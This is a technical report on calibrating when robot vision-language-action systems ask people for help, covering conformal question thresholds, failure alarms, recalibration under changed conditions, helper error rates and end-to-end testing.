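Ren and colleagues labeled 400 single-step scenarios in about 1.5 hours and 400 multi-step scenarios in about four hours. Hi Robot's planner writes a command every second, so a developer using it should count a decision only when the command changes. Otherwise a one-minute episode has 60 decisions, and the episode's score comes from the hardest one.

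### When to ask, and when to recalibrate

Asking about an ambiguous request is least disruptive before the arm moves. Some choices only appear later, for example when the robot opens a drawer and finds two spoons, so the program should check for ambiguity again before each new subtask.

A question after an alarm is harder to calibrate. The robot may have dropped something, which rarely happens in episodes that follow the right subtasks. It also has different options, as it might try again, try another wording or hand over the controls. The calibration episodes therefore have to include these decisions, with the alarm running at its final threshold. Asking the person only to confirm the one remaining subtask is safe without recalibration, provided the person answers correctly.

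| Change | What to recalibrate |
|---|---|
| Planner, its prompt or the number of candidates | The question threshold, and the alarm if the VLA now receives different commands |
| VLA | The alarm, any check on wording, and the question threshold, because the VLA may leave objects in different places |
| Object detector | Questions about which object the person means |
| Users or kinds of request | The question threshold |

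As with R2-VLA's memory updates, the old guarantee does not apply to the changed robot. A fixed list of skills makes recalibration easier because, when only the planner changes, the old labels remain valid and the program only has to compute new probabilities. Newly generated options need new labels.

### Ask-to-Clarify: one system that talks and then acts

*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot to ask questions but does not calibrate when it asks them. The robot has two modes. In the first, a planner built on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters talks with the person while the arm stays still. In the second, a diffusion policy moves the arm to carry out the clarified instruction.

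The planner switches modes by writing special tokens. One marks the request as ambiguous and leads to a question, and another marks it as resolved. The planner then writes either a third token, which starts the arm, or a fourth, which signals a refusal, for instance because the object isn't there.

Training had two stages:

- In the first, the planner learned from 1,150 dialogues that a large model had written about 410 camera images. Each dialogue has an ambiguous instruction, one to three questions with answers, and a clear instruction. People checked them all.
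- In the second, Lin and colleagues froze the planner and trained the diffusion policy on 410 demonstrations with clear instructions. They also trained an adapter that combines the instruction with what the planner's image features show.

The planner had to stay frozen in the second stage, because fine-tuning even part of it made it lose its ability to hold a dialogue. When a simple average replaced the adapter, the robot never succeeded, because the diffusion policy then received inputs that were over 95% alike for different instructions about the same scene.

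The tests used a real arm on 11 tasks, such as pouring from one of three cups, with 20 trials each.

| System | Instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous | 82.7% |
| Planner with 72 billion parameters, plus $\pi_0$ | Ambiguous | 78.2% |
| $\pi_0$ alone | Clear | 79.1% |
| Planner with 72 billion parameters, plus programmed movements | Ambiguous | 8.6% |

With 220 trials each, the first three results are too close to rank. Ask-to-Clarify did about as well when it received clear instructions, so the dialogue caused few failures. It succeeded half the time on the hardest task, dropping a cube through a slot.

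These results don't show whether the robot asks only when it should. Every test task began with an ambiguous instruction, as did every training dialogue, so a robot that questioned every request could have scored just as well. Lin and colleagues also give no upper limit on how often the planner fails to ask. Training makes the ambiguity token likely in situations like those in the dialogues but doesn't tie its probability to an error rate.

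### A threshold on the switching signal

A developer could add the missing limit by setting a threshold on $u$, the probability that the planner gives to the ambiguity token at the start of its reply. The developer collects 99 ambiguous instructions that the planner has not trained on, records $u$ for each, and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest value. The robot asks whenever $u$ is at or above the threshold.

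On average, the robot then fails to question 10% of new ambiguous instructions from the same source. To be 95% sure that the failure rate stays within 10% for a particular calibration set, the developer would use the fifth-lowest value instead. If a dialogue can take several rounds, its score is the lowest $u$ reached while the request was still ambiguous.

This limit doesn't cover clear instructions, so the developer should test a separate set of those and count the needless questions. If the planner gives almost no probability to the ambiguity token in more than a tenth of ambiguous cases, the threshold will be close to zero and the robot will ask nearly every time. The limit also doesn't cover useless questions, such as asking about color when both mugs are red, or wrong conclusions from good answers.

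Some hosted models do not provide token probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) instead has the model write two numbers, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request is. The agent asks when the second number passes a threshold. In a text-based household simulation where half the tasks lacked necessary details, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 73% over a prompt with a single confidence number. The threshold has no guarantee and the agents weren't robots, but a developer could calibrate the second number the same way as $u$.

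### Choosing the wording, and when to leave it alone

A correct subtask can still fail because of its wording, as with "grasp the screw" in the earlier example. *VLA Grounder* uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite instructions into commands that a frozen VLA follows better. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a calibrated check on whether to rewrite the instruction.

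A video model first described recordings of $\pi_{0.5}$ at work, step by step. A language model wrote 16 variants of each series of commands, and the VLA tried them all. On the real arm, this search took 320 attempts per task. A smaller model then learned to produce the best commands from the camera images, with a new command for each prediction.

A small network called the improvement head looks at the first image and the instruction and predicts how much rewording will change the success rate. To set the threshold for this prediction, the program takes the same kind of quantile as KnowNo, but only over calibration cases in which rewording lowered success. The robot uses the new wording only if the prediction reaches the threshold, which gives

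$$P(\text{reword} \mid \text{rewording is harmful}) \le \alpha.$$

The simulated tests covered 200 combinations of task, scene and instruction, and the limit $\alpha$ was 10%.

| Rule | Harmful cases reworded, simulation | Harmful cases reworded, real arm | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reword | 0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Always reword | 100% | 100% | 70.9% |
| Reword if the head predicts no loss | 38.9% | 61.1% | 75.0% |
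| Calibrated threshold | 9.3% | 2.2% | 76.0% |

Always rewording barely helped, because it hurt performance in about 44% of simulated cases. Almost all the benefit came from choosing when to reword, and calibration contributed one of the six percentage points gained. On the real arm, success on the four training tasks rose from 50% to 82.5%. On a microwave task with a reworded request, the VLA alone succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 47% with uncalibrated rewording and 70% with the calibrated check.

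The real-arm guarantee is based on very few situations. The reported rates correspond to 90 harmful episodes out of 360, or three of the 12 combinations of task and condition, and the calibration episodes came from the same combinations. The guarantee therefore covers only further episodes in those situations. To cover new situations, the developer would have to count each situation once, rather than each episode, and a 10% limit would then require at least nine harmful situations. Jeong and colleagues say the guarantee holds only for changes like those in the calibration data.

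Updating the wording during the episode worked better than rewriting the instruction once, succeeding 75.0% of the time rather than 71.3%. In one trial, a person took a green cube back out of the blue basket. The VLA alone put the cube in the wrong basket, but with a new command it put the cube in the right one. The extra model increased the time per prediction from 68 to 274 milliseconds.

This robot never asks anyone for help. When the check rejects a new wording, the VLA gets the original instruction, which may not work either. A developer could have the robot respond to a rejection by asking the person to click on the object or take over.

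### Asking which object the person means

Often the only doubt is which visible object a phrase refers to. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, describe a robot that might hand over disinfectant when someone asks for hairspray. Their method gives each visible object a probability of being the target, based on how often the vision-language model was right on labeled examples with similar images and phrases. It does not use the model's own confidence.

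They then build conformal questions in two ways. The image-wise method ranks all the objects, keeps the top five and asks about them in turn. The object-wise method treats each object as a yes-or-no case and asks only if both answers remain plausible. On photographs of cluttered scenes, both found the target more often than the other methods for any given number of questions.

The image-wise method did best when the robot could ask only a few questions, but it cannot include the target if five other objects rank higher. If that happens in 12% of scenes, no threshold can give 90% coverage. The object-wise method avoids this problem, but its guarantee applies to each object separately. If each of seven objects had an independent 10% chance of error, all seven would be right in only 48% of scenes.

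*Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) makes the same point about robots that reassemble themselves and face hundreds of decisions in an episode. A developer who wants a guarantee for the whole scene should calibrate on each scene's worst object.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a real robot on requests such as "pick all medical objects". Three versions of their method failed in 2, 10 and 11 of 70 trials, while GPT-5.1 failed in 29 when it made the decisions without their uncertainty estimates. Most failures involved the wrong object. The three versions used a planner or a simple threshold to decide when to ask, so the trials support the uncertainty estimate but don't test the conformal guarantee.

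### Adding up the errors

None of these papers derives a limit for a calibrated question followed by a VLA, so the following derivation is this report's own reasoning. It uses only the union bound, which states that the chance that at least one of two events occurs is at most the sum of their chances.

Let $Q$ be the event that the question stage loses the right subtask at some point in the task. Let $E$ be the event that execution fails even when the VLA receives every right subtask. If each happens in at most 10% of tasks and the person answers correctly, then

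$$P(\text{task fails}) \le P(Q) + P(E) \le 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.$$

In the worst case, 10 of 100 tasks fail because of a wrong subtask and a different 10 because of a bad movement, for a total of 20. This bound does not require the two kinds of failure to be independent, and any overlap makes the total smaller. *CompCPZ* (2026) uses the same bound to add up errors over the parts of a single instruction.

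Limiting an alarm's false alarms does not guarantee that execution failures stay within their 10% limit. Suppose the VLA fails in 25% of tasks even with the right subtasks. An alarm that never sounds has no false alarms, but it prevents none of these failures, so adding the 10% allowed at the language level gives a total limit of 35%. If the alarm catches 40% of the failures and a helper saves all of those tasks, 15% of tasks still fail, and the total limit is 25%.

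To get the second figure, the developer has to run the VLA with the right subtasks, the alarm and the helper, and count failures. With a single alarm threshold fixed beforehand, 12 or fewer failures in 200 episodes would establish the 10% limit with 95% confidence. If the question threshold also has 95% confidence for its particular calibration set, both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence.

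The test scenes must allow more than one task, or a VLA that ignores its instructions could pass. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that received no instructions succeeded in 86% to nearly 100% of episodes on three LIBERO suites, where each scene has only one task. On LIBERO-Goal, where all tasks share a scene, it succeeded in 9.8%. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gave $\pi_{0.5}$ instructions not to do a task, and the model did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

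The developer can also divide the 20% unevenly. A 5% limit on the question stage leaves 15% for execution, which makes the robot test easier to pass but means more questions.

The union bound can be too cautious when the same tasks are hard for both stages. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the bound in language-processing pipelines by calibrating on the worst score from any stage. With a 90% target for three stages together, this covered 96.4% of cases, compared with 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% for separate 90% thresholds. With an 80% target, it covered only 76.6%. The method requires a comparable score for every stage, and a VLA has no labeled correct answer from which to compute one.

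*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) suggests multiplying the planner's probability for a step by an estimate of how likely the robot is to carry it out. If the planner gives "grasp the screw" a probability of 0.90 but the VLA's estimated chance of success is 0.10, the product is 0.09. A threshold of 0.20 would exclude that step, and the robot would ask for help. The paper leaves a formal guarantee to future work. To calibrate such a score for task success, the developer would again have to run the robot to find out whether the VLA can carry out each correct step.

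## Testing the robot and its helper together, and under changed conditions

A planner, a VLA, an alarm and a helper can all do well in separate tests and still fail together. The alarm may come too late for anyone to act on it, or the helper may pick the wrong mug. The developer therefore has to test the whole system, preferably in this order:

1. Fix the policy, the thresholds, the wording of the questions and the helper's instructions.
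2. Run the robot from the same starting positions with no help, constant help, random help and calibrated help.
3. Measure success with help, the ask rate, false alarms, missed failures, and the time between each alarm and the point where the failure becomes irreversible.
4. Report the results for each task as well as on average, with intervals.
5. Change one condition at a time and repeat.
6. Replace any simulated helper with the people who will do the job.

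### What to count and what to compare

The developer should report both an intervention rate and the number of requests per task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps at which the robot is stopping or getting help, averaged over episodes. In a 200-step episode, ten one-step questions and one ten-step takeover both give a rate of 5%, but the ten questions are probably more annoying.

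A single score that combines success and ask rate can rate two robots equally when few owners would. *PACT* (2026), for example, divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. This gives 0.60 to a robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time, and also to one that asks at every second step and is right 90% of the time. A developer can instead set separate limits on the error rate and the ask rate. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) does this by certifying only settings that pass a statistical test for both. If no setting passes, the developer needs looser limits or a better score for deciding when to ask.

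Running every episode twice from the same start, once with help and once without, gives a more precise estimate of the benefit. In the earlier example of 100 made-up episodes, help turned 12 failures into successes and one success into a failure, so successes rose from 70 to 81. The paired results give a 95% interval for the improvement of about 4 to 18 percentage points. Two separate sets of 100 episodes would give an interval of about −1 to 23 points, which includes zero, so it would be unclear whether help did any good.

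Testing the robot without help shows whether help improves its performance, and testing it with constant help shows how good the helper is. Giving help at random times, but as often as the robot would ask for it, shows whether the robot asks at the right moments. Liu and colleagues included this random comparison in their tests of R2-VLA.

However, beating random requests is not enough to show that a robot's requests for help are useful. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms that made a simulated robot stop and start the task again. In 5 of 15 comparisons, the alarms led to a reliably lower penalty than random alarms at the same rate. But an alarm with a deliberately reversed score also beat random alarms in all four of its tests. In all 15 comparisons, the alarms failed to produce a reliably lower penalty than never stopping the robot.

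### An average of 90% with one task at 60%

Suppose the developer tests a calibrated question on ten tasks, with 30 episodes each, and aims for 90% coverage.

| | Episodes with the right option in the set | Coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine tasks | 28 of 30 | 93% | 79% to 98% |
| Putting away glasses | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| All ten tasks | 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

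Average coverage meets the target exactly, so the conformal guarantee holds, but someone who mainly wants the robot to put away glasses gets only 60% coverage. Chance can't explain the gap, since a task with a true coverage of 90% would do this badly less than once in 10,000 tests. As with risk control, this task needs its own calibration on new episodes.

The interval for all ten tasks applies only to these tasks in these proportions. To make a claim about similar tasks, the developer has to treat each task, not each episode, as one data point. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this for the extra cost of one alarm, the interval widened from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

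### An alarm after the glass has fallen

Suppose a robot drops a glass in each of five episodes and the alarm sounds every time. In four episodes it sounds 20, 10, 6 and 4 seconds before the glass falls, and in the fifth it sounds one second after. The detection rate is 100%, but a helper who needs 5 seconds to respond can save only three of the glasses, and a helper who needs 12 seconds can save only one. The developer should therefore report the share of failures in which the alarm sounds early enough for the helper to respond, based on the helper's measured delay. Holding the arm still after an alarm gives the helper more time, but won't save a glass that is already slipping.

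Ordinary detection scores don't show this difference. On LIBERO-Plus, Seligmann and colleagues found that STAC had better precision and recall, but their own chunk comparison detected failures earlier.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) label when a failure begins. They went frame by frame through 500 LIBERO-10 episodes from each of three VLAs and marked where the robot first clearly deviated from the task, for instance by missing the object or freezing. If the robot recovered and succeeded, they also marked the recovery.

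Such labels take a lot of work, so FailureSpot trains its failure predictor in two stages. First, the predictor learns from automatic labels, which are high when successive chunks disagree or the commanded movements are large. Then a person marks when failure starts in the episodes the predictor is most uncertain about, which numbered at most 23 in these experiments. The predictor trained on three tasks, and the table shows its ROC-AUC on the other seven. Scoring by time step tests whether the predictor can distinguish moments after a failure starts from normal ones.

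| Policy | FailureSpot, by time step | Best other method, by time step | FailureSpot, by episode | Best other method, by episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 91% | 77% | 82% | 70% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 86% | 84% | 83% | 81% |
| OpenVLA | 67% | 68% | 56% | 59% |

The improvement was large for $\pi_0$, small for $\pi_0$-FAST and absent for OpenVLA. Most of the improvement came from the human labels. With automatic labels alone, the simpler of FailureSpot's two networks scored 31% by time step on $\pi_0$, worse than guessing. This is probably because $\pi_0$ often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces consistent chunks. Adding human labels for randomly chosen episodes raised the score to 78%, and labeling the most uncertain episodes instead raised it to 91%.

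At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot raised the alarm, on average, slightly before failure began. Individual alarms can still be late, and detections made long after a failure began also count toward the time-step score. Ma and colleagues did not test whether anyone could have used the alarms to save the task.

### Finding the last moment when help works

A robot that misses a grasp can often try again, so a failure starts before it becomes irreversible. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues located the last recoverable moment by saving the state of the simulator and the policy after every chunk, then rerunning the episode several times from each saved state. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

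OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 episodes on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of these had a saved state from which the policy could recover by continuing. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a fixed recovery routine, in which it froze, let go of any object and pulled back. In those 34, the last recoverable state typically came at step 64 of 220, but an alarm based on the time since the gripper's last noticeable movement went off at step 133 on average. In the other 32 failures, neither option worked from any saved state, so an earlier alarm would not have been enough. A person might save some of these, which a developer can test by giving the helper control from the same saved states.

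The costs also determine how many false alarms are acceptable. In these tests, restarting cost as much as the time for ten typical successful episodes. The alarm caught 88% of failures and saved 87 steps each time, which is worth 0.079 restarts per failure. A false alarm cost 1.24 restarts, including the new attempt. With 13.7% of episodes failing, the break-even false-alarm rate is

$$f^* = \frac{0.137}{0.863}\times\frac{0.079}{1.24} \approx 1.0\%.$$

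The developers had set the threshold for a 5% rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. A SAFE-style predictor with the same target reached 26.5% on new tasks. Asking a person a quick question is much less disruptive than restarting, so the break-even rate would be higher, but the developer can calculate it the same way, using the disruption from a question instead of a restart.

In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) count an alarm as timely only if it comes after the mistake begins and early enough for the correction to start while recovery is still possible. Their system predicts what the cameras should show if the current action chunk is working and compares this with the actual images. In simulated household tasks with deliberate disturbances, it raised a timely alarm for 78% of failures, compared with 69% for a predictor that used the policy's features. But the success rate was only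 48%, because the same VLA had to supply the correction and could not always do so.

CheckVLA's conformal band limits false alarms to 5%, but only for the first intervention in an episode. The developer therefore has to test second and third requests separately.

### Why changed conditions break the calibration

A threshold set on past successes no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate once a change shifts the scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 10% false alarms. If someone moves the camera and every score rises by one standard deviation, 39% of successful episodes will trigger an alarm. If the scores fall by the same amount, only 1% will, and the robot will probably miss more failures.

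New objects, different wording and moved cameras can shift the scores this way because they change the policy's inputs. For example, INSIGHT's calibrated threshold missed its recall target when objects and positions changed. Fine-tuning can also shift the scores this way, even when the inputs stay the same.

A developer can check for such a shift with 50 new successful episodes. If the true false-alarm rate is 10%, about five of them should trigger an alarm. There is only about a 2% chance that ten or more will, so a count that high is a good reason to recalibrate.

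### SAFECAST: calibrating on deliberate changes

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds altered episodes to the data that SAFE uses for training and calibration. These contrast sets change the scene or the wording but not the task, for example by putting an extra object on the table or replacing "pick up" with "grab". The policy runs again under each change, so the new episodes have their own outcomes.

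In simulation, the predictor was trained on LIBERO-Spatial and its variations and tested on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus episodes per policy. On a real Franka arm, the test included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table shows F1 scores averaged over nominal false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%.

| Method | $\pi_0$, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | $\pi_0$, real arm | $\pi_0$-FAST, real arm |
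|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 71% | 86% | 41% | 75% |
| SAFECAST | 75% | 87% | 54% | 81% |
| Always predict failure | 53% | 83% | 73% | 77% |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but with $\pi_0$ on the real arm, always predicting failure scored higher than either method. Most of these limits are too loose for practical use. At a 10% limit with $\pi_0$ on the real arm, SAFECAST raised F1 from 17% to 30%, so it still missed most failures.

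Pooling more kinds of change, including lighting, table texture and grammar, generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and rephrasings. On a real robot arm, training the predictor in simulation and calibrating it on altered real episodes gave an F1 of 52%, compared with 48% when all the data came from the real arm.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that SAFECAST improves detection without restoring the guarantee. A threshold calibrated on a mixture of changes can have a valid limit for new episodes from the same mixture, but not for a change outside the mixture or for any single kind of change within it.

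### VLA-Scope: naming the change first

Before it predicts failure, *VLA-Scope* uses the first image and the instruction to assess whether the situation is unfamiliar and assign it to one of seven categories of change: background, camera, language, light, noise, layout or robot starting position. It then updates its failure prediction with each action.

The experiments used OpenVLA on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, holding out each task in turn, with 500 normal starting situations and 200 episodes for each category of change. VLA-Scope flagged 85% of changed situations and 6% of normal ones, and named the category correctly 91% of the time. It flagged every camera change but only 61% of layout changes. OpenVLA failed most often under camera changes, in 77.5% of episodes, but in only 27.5% under layout changes, so an alarm for every unfamiliar scene would interrupt many episodes that would have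 succeeded.

After 60 actions, the failure predictor had a ROC-AUC of 85%, compared with 81% for SAFE's MLP. Its score at that step was above 0.5 in 71% of failures and 13% of successes. But a robot asks for help the first time its score crosses the threshold, and by step 60 the score had crossed it at least once in 84% of failures and 51% of successes. A developer who looked only at the score at step 60 would expect about a quarter as many false alarms as actually occurred.

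VLA-Scope also only improves detection, because its threshold of 0.5 has no conformal guarantee. It predicts failure only in situations it has flagged as unfamiliar, so it would have made no prediction for 45 of the 649 failures in changed episodes. It also checks for changes only at the start of an episode, so it would not recognize that someone had bumped the camera halfway through. The category of change it identifies could still make a request more useful. For example, the robot could ask the helper to check the camera.

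### ConformalDAgger: learning the threshold from corrections

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adjust the calibration while the robot works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each predicted action and asks the expert for help when the interval is too wide. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the program updates the interval's half-width $q_t$:

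$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the expert's action and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $p_t$ is the probability of getting feedback at that step. Without feedback, the interval stays the same. If $\alpha$ is 10%, $\gamma$ is 1 cm and the expert gives feedback at one step in five, a miss widens the interval by 4.5 cm on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.5 cm on each side. Dividing by $p_t$ makes each correction larger to compensate for the steps without feedback.

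As with the adaptive ranges for joystick control, the promised 10% miss rate still holds when conditions change, but only in the long run. If no error can exceed 20 cm, the miss rate in this example can differ from 10% by at most $25/T$ after $T$ steps. Up to 35% of the steps in a 100-step episode could therefore be misses, and the rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 10% only after 2,500 steps. Strictly, this bound can hold only on average over the possible timings of feedback, because a robot that happened to get no feedback would never adjust.

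ConformalDAgger also resets the interval at the start of each episode, so no episode lasts long enough for the long-run guarantee to apply. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work for limited periods. The guarantee also doesn't cover task success or the interval width at which the robot asks for help, which they set by hand. The intervals could contain the expert's action at nine easy steps, miss it at the grasp, and still meet the 10% target for misses.

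The method helps detect when the expert wants something different. When the expert changed where a cup should go in simulation, the share of steps with expert feedback rose from about 20% to 60%, compared with about 30% for EnsembleDAgger. The retrained policy also adapted faster. When only the robot's starting position changed, the two methods did about equally well. These experiments assume that the expert answers every request.

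### A helper who is right 90% of the time

In the proof of KnowNo's guarantee, Ren and colleagues count every step where the robot gets help as correct. Suppose the robot has 95% coverage, never fails in execution, and gets correct answers to 90% of its questions, and that the wrong answers are independent of one another and of coverage.

| Questions | Success with a perfect helper | Success with a helper who is right 90% of the time |
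|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| One question in 30% of tasks | 95% | 92% |
| One question in every task | 95% | 86% |
| Three questions in every task | 95% | 69% |

If the robot asks one question in every task, no threshold can bring success above 90%. If it asks in 30% of tasks, it needs about 98% coverage to get back to 95% success, but that stricter threshold will make it ask more often and so get more wrong answers. Following this helper's answers even lowers the success rate if the robot's preferred option would be right in 92% of the cases where it asks.

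The developer can measure the helper's error rate by asking questions with known answers. If the helper gets 10 out of 100 wrong, the true error rate is likely between about 6% and 17%. Risk control already accounts for such errors, but only those made by the helper used in calibration.

Studies of robot supervision suggest ways to measure delay and attention. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), operators with different levels of experience watched the same recording of a robot exploring a tunnel and could each intervene once. Because they all saw the same events, their intervention times could be compared directly. A developer could likewise show recorded VLA failures to future helpers and compare when they react with the last moment at which recovery was still possible.

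In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), twenty people supervised a live four-legged Spot robot while doing other work. They had three ten-minute sessions, with no alerts, alerts at a fixed threshold, or alerts timed by a learned policy, and had to judge whether each alert required action. Their situation was closer to a real helper's than that of an expert who watches one arm all day.

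The helper's availability can matter as much as the robot's uncertainty. In the simulations of *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), letting robots call only when staff were available halved both the number of calls and the time robots spent waiting. The paper also warns that calls can interrupt nurses, that clinical studies associate such interruptions with errors, and that frequent calls add to the alerts staff must filter. A robot arm can wait for a free helper if it is holding a mug securely, but not if the mug is slipping.

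### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks in almost every episode | The score barely separates failures from successes, or the limit is too strict for the amount of data | Compare scores from successes and failures; count the calibration episodes |
| The robot rarely asks but often fails | The policy is confidently wrong | Look at the scores in failed episodes; try a predictor trained on outcomes |
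| False alarms exceed their limit | Conditions or the policy changed, or the developer calibrated single moments instead of whole episodes | Test 50 new successes; use each episode's highest score relative to the threshold |
| Alarms are correct but tasks still fail | The alarm is late, the helper is slow, or the failure was never recoverable | Give a helper control from saved states before and at the alarm |
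| Calibrated help is no better than random help | The robot asks at moments when help makes no difference | Count rescued and spoiled episodes at each request |
| Success falls when help is available | The helper does worse than the policy, or returns the arm in an unfamiliar position | Test constant help; watch what happens after each handover |
| The average is good but one task is poor | Easy tasks hide the hard one | Report each task with an interval; calibrate the poor one separately |
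| The person answers correctly but the arm does the wrong thing | The VLA does not follow the words | Give two different commands from the same starting position |
| Detection looks nearly perfect in tests but not in use | Failed episodes last longer, so the score measures time | Cut all episodes of a task to the same length |
| Answers get worse over a shift | The helper is tired, or has stopped taking frequent false alarms seriously | Mix in questions with known answers; track errors and delays by hour |
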